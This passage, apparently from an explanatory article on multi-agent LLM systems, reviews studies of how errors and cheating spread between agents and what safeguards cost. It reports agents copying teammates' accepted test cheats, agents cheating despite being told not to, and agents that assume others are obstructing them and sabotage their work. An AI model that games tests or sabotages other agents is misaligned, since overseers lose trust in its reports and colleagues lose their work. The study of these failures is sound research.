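The record was accurate, since the teammate had submitted that code and it had passed, so disbelieving it would have been wrong. The mistake was to treat what a teammate had done as permission to break a rule. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't make this mistake, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats much more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

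A shared library can spread cheating in the same way. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a research team's platform that automatically stored every accepted proof, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones.

### What safer practices cost

Attaching a source to every claim is the most direct way to address the problem in the ibuprofen example. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed unverified claims through five agents in a row, each summarising the claim for the next. They used five small open models. In some runs the agents passed on plain text, and in others they passed on a structured record of the claim, its source, the evidence, whether the evidence supported the claim, and the claim's history. The table shows how many claims kept their original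 meaning after the fifth agent.

| Chain | Plain text | Structured record |
|---|---|---|
| One model used five times | 63% | 97% |
| Five different models | 31% | 96% |

Some of this gain may come from the format, since an agent filling in a field marked "claim" can copy the text it received instead of rewriting it. The method also makes messages longer, and agents don't always maintain the record. In the mixed chain, Mistral 7B preserved the whole record only 65% of the time. The method doesn't check claims, so it would have preserved the misreading of the kidney study too, though with a link that would have let the next agent find the mistake.

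Messages would need only one more field to distinguish first-hand evidence from relayed claims. Yan and colleagues recommend making this distinction but didn't test a label for it. The label should help most when honest agents repeat one another, because a reader could see that four messages go back to one witness. It would do little against a lying agent, which can label an invented claim as first-hand.

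Checking everything is expensive, so it makes sense to check a claim when

chance that it is wrong × harm if it is wrong > cost of checking

Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, checking it takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of harm, and a check always finds the error. The check isn't worthwhile if the error would do 10 units of harm (0.5 < 1), but it is if the error would do 1,000 (50 > 1). Balanced mode comes closest to testing this idea, although it selects claims by the sender's influence rather than by the harm they could do. It used about 45% more tokens than Speed mode and produced 3 points more usable, error-free output. Moving from Balanced to Strict mode used another 87% and added 2 points.

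Timing also matters. Becker and colleagues tried a verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It never improved accuracy and sometimes lowered it by 7 or 8 points, perhaps because the agents had already committed to an answer. A one-sentence warning at the start worked better. It said that the extra information might be unreliable, without mentioning who wrote it. Under voting, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three agents had read a false passage, with no significant loss when the passage was true.

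Keeping a record of each agent's reliability would let a team trust some members more than others. Raja (2026), in *Grading the Narrators*, borrows a method from Islamic scholars, who graded each person in the chain that passed down a saying of the Prophet Muhammad and rated the chain by its weakest member. Raja took 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, corrupted some, and assigned them to simulated processing steps with known error rates. The method graded three of the four steps about right. It never graded the worst, which corrupted 18% of its claims, because that step appeared too rarely in the audited sample.

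The system also quarantined 4,057 claims, 29% of those in the test, because they had passed through a step it had rejected. Most of these claims were probably sound, since that step was designed to corrupt only 15% of its claims. The system never cleared more than 4.8% of claims for use. Reliability records may work better as one measure among several. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, combined them with outside checks, limits on communication and the isolation of unreliable agents. In a team of six different agents, the share of false claims fell from 11.8% to 7.2% and accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.7%.

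The argument for mixing model families is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a harmless example in which 30 agents started on the same software project at once and 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. But models from different developers also share many mistakes, and mixing may cause problems. In the plain-text chains that Cao and Dou tested, the mixed team garbled far more claims than single-model teams did. They ran the five models in only one order, so a weak model near the end could explain this result as well as mixing could.

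### When agents trust too little

Suspicious agents can waste work or destroy it. Anthropic told three agents to convert the same program into three different languages, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. In another experiment, agents built a game together, and two of the newer models avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of one another's files. Agents that avoid conflict this way gain little from one another's work.

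Groups can also ignore the one member who is right. Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions to make, such as which candidate to hire. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts were spread among individual agents. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. To succeed, an agent had to speak up against the apparent consensus, and the others had to believe it.

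In a third test, agents did worse if they trusted too much. An agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate, and it could identify the liar only by noticing which scout contradicted the others. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust can solve both problems. An agent that became more sceptical of everyone would be harder for the lying scout to fool, but it would also be less likely to believe a colleague who had the decisive fact.

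An agent that discounts every message from an AI will give less weight to other agents' corrections as well as to their bad examples. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single unlabelled cheat in the shared record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 when one honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 when there were two warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents then cheated despite them.
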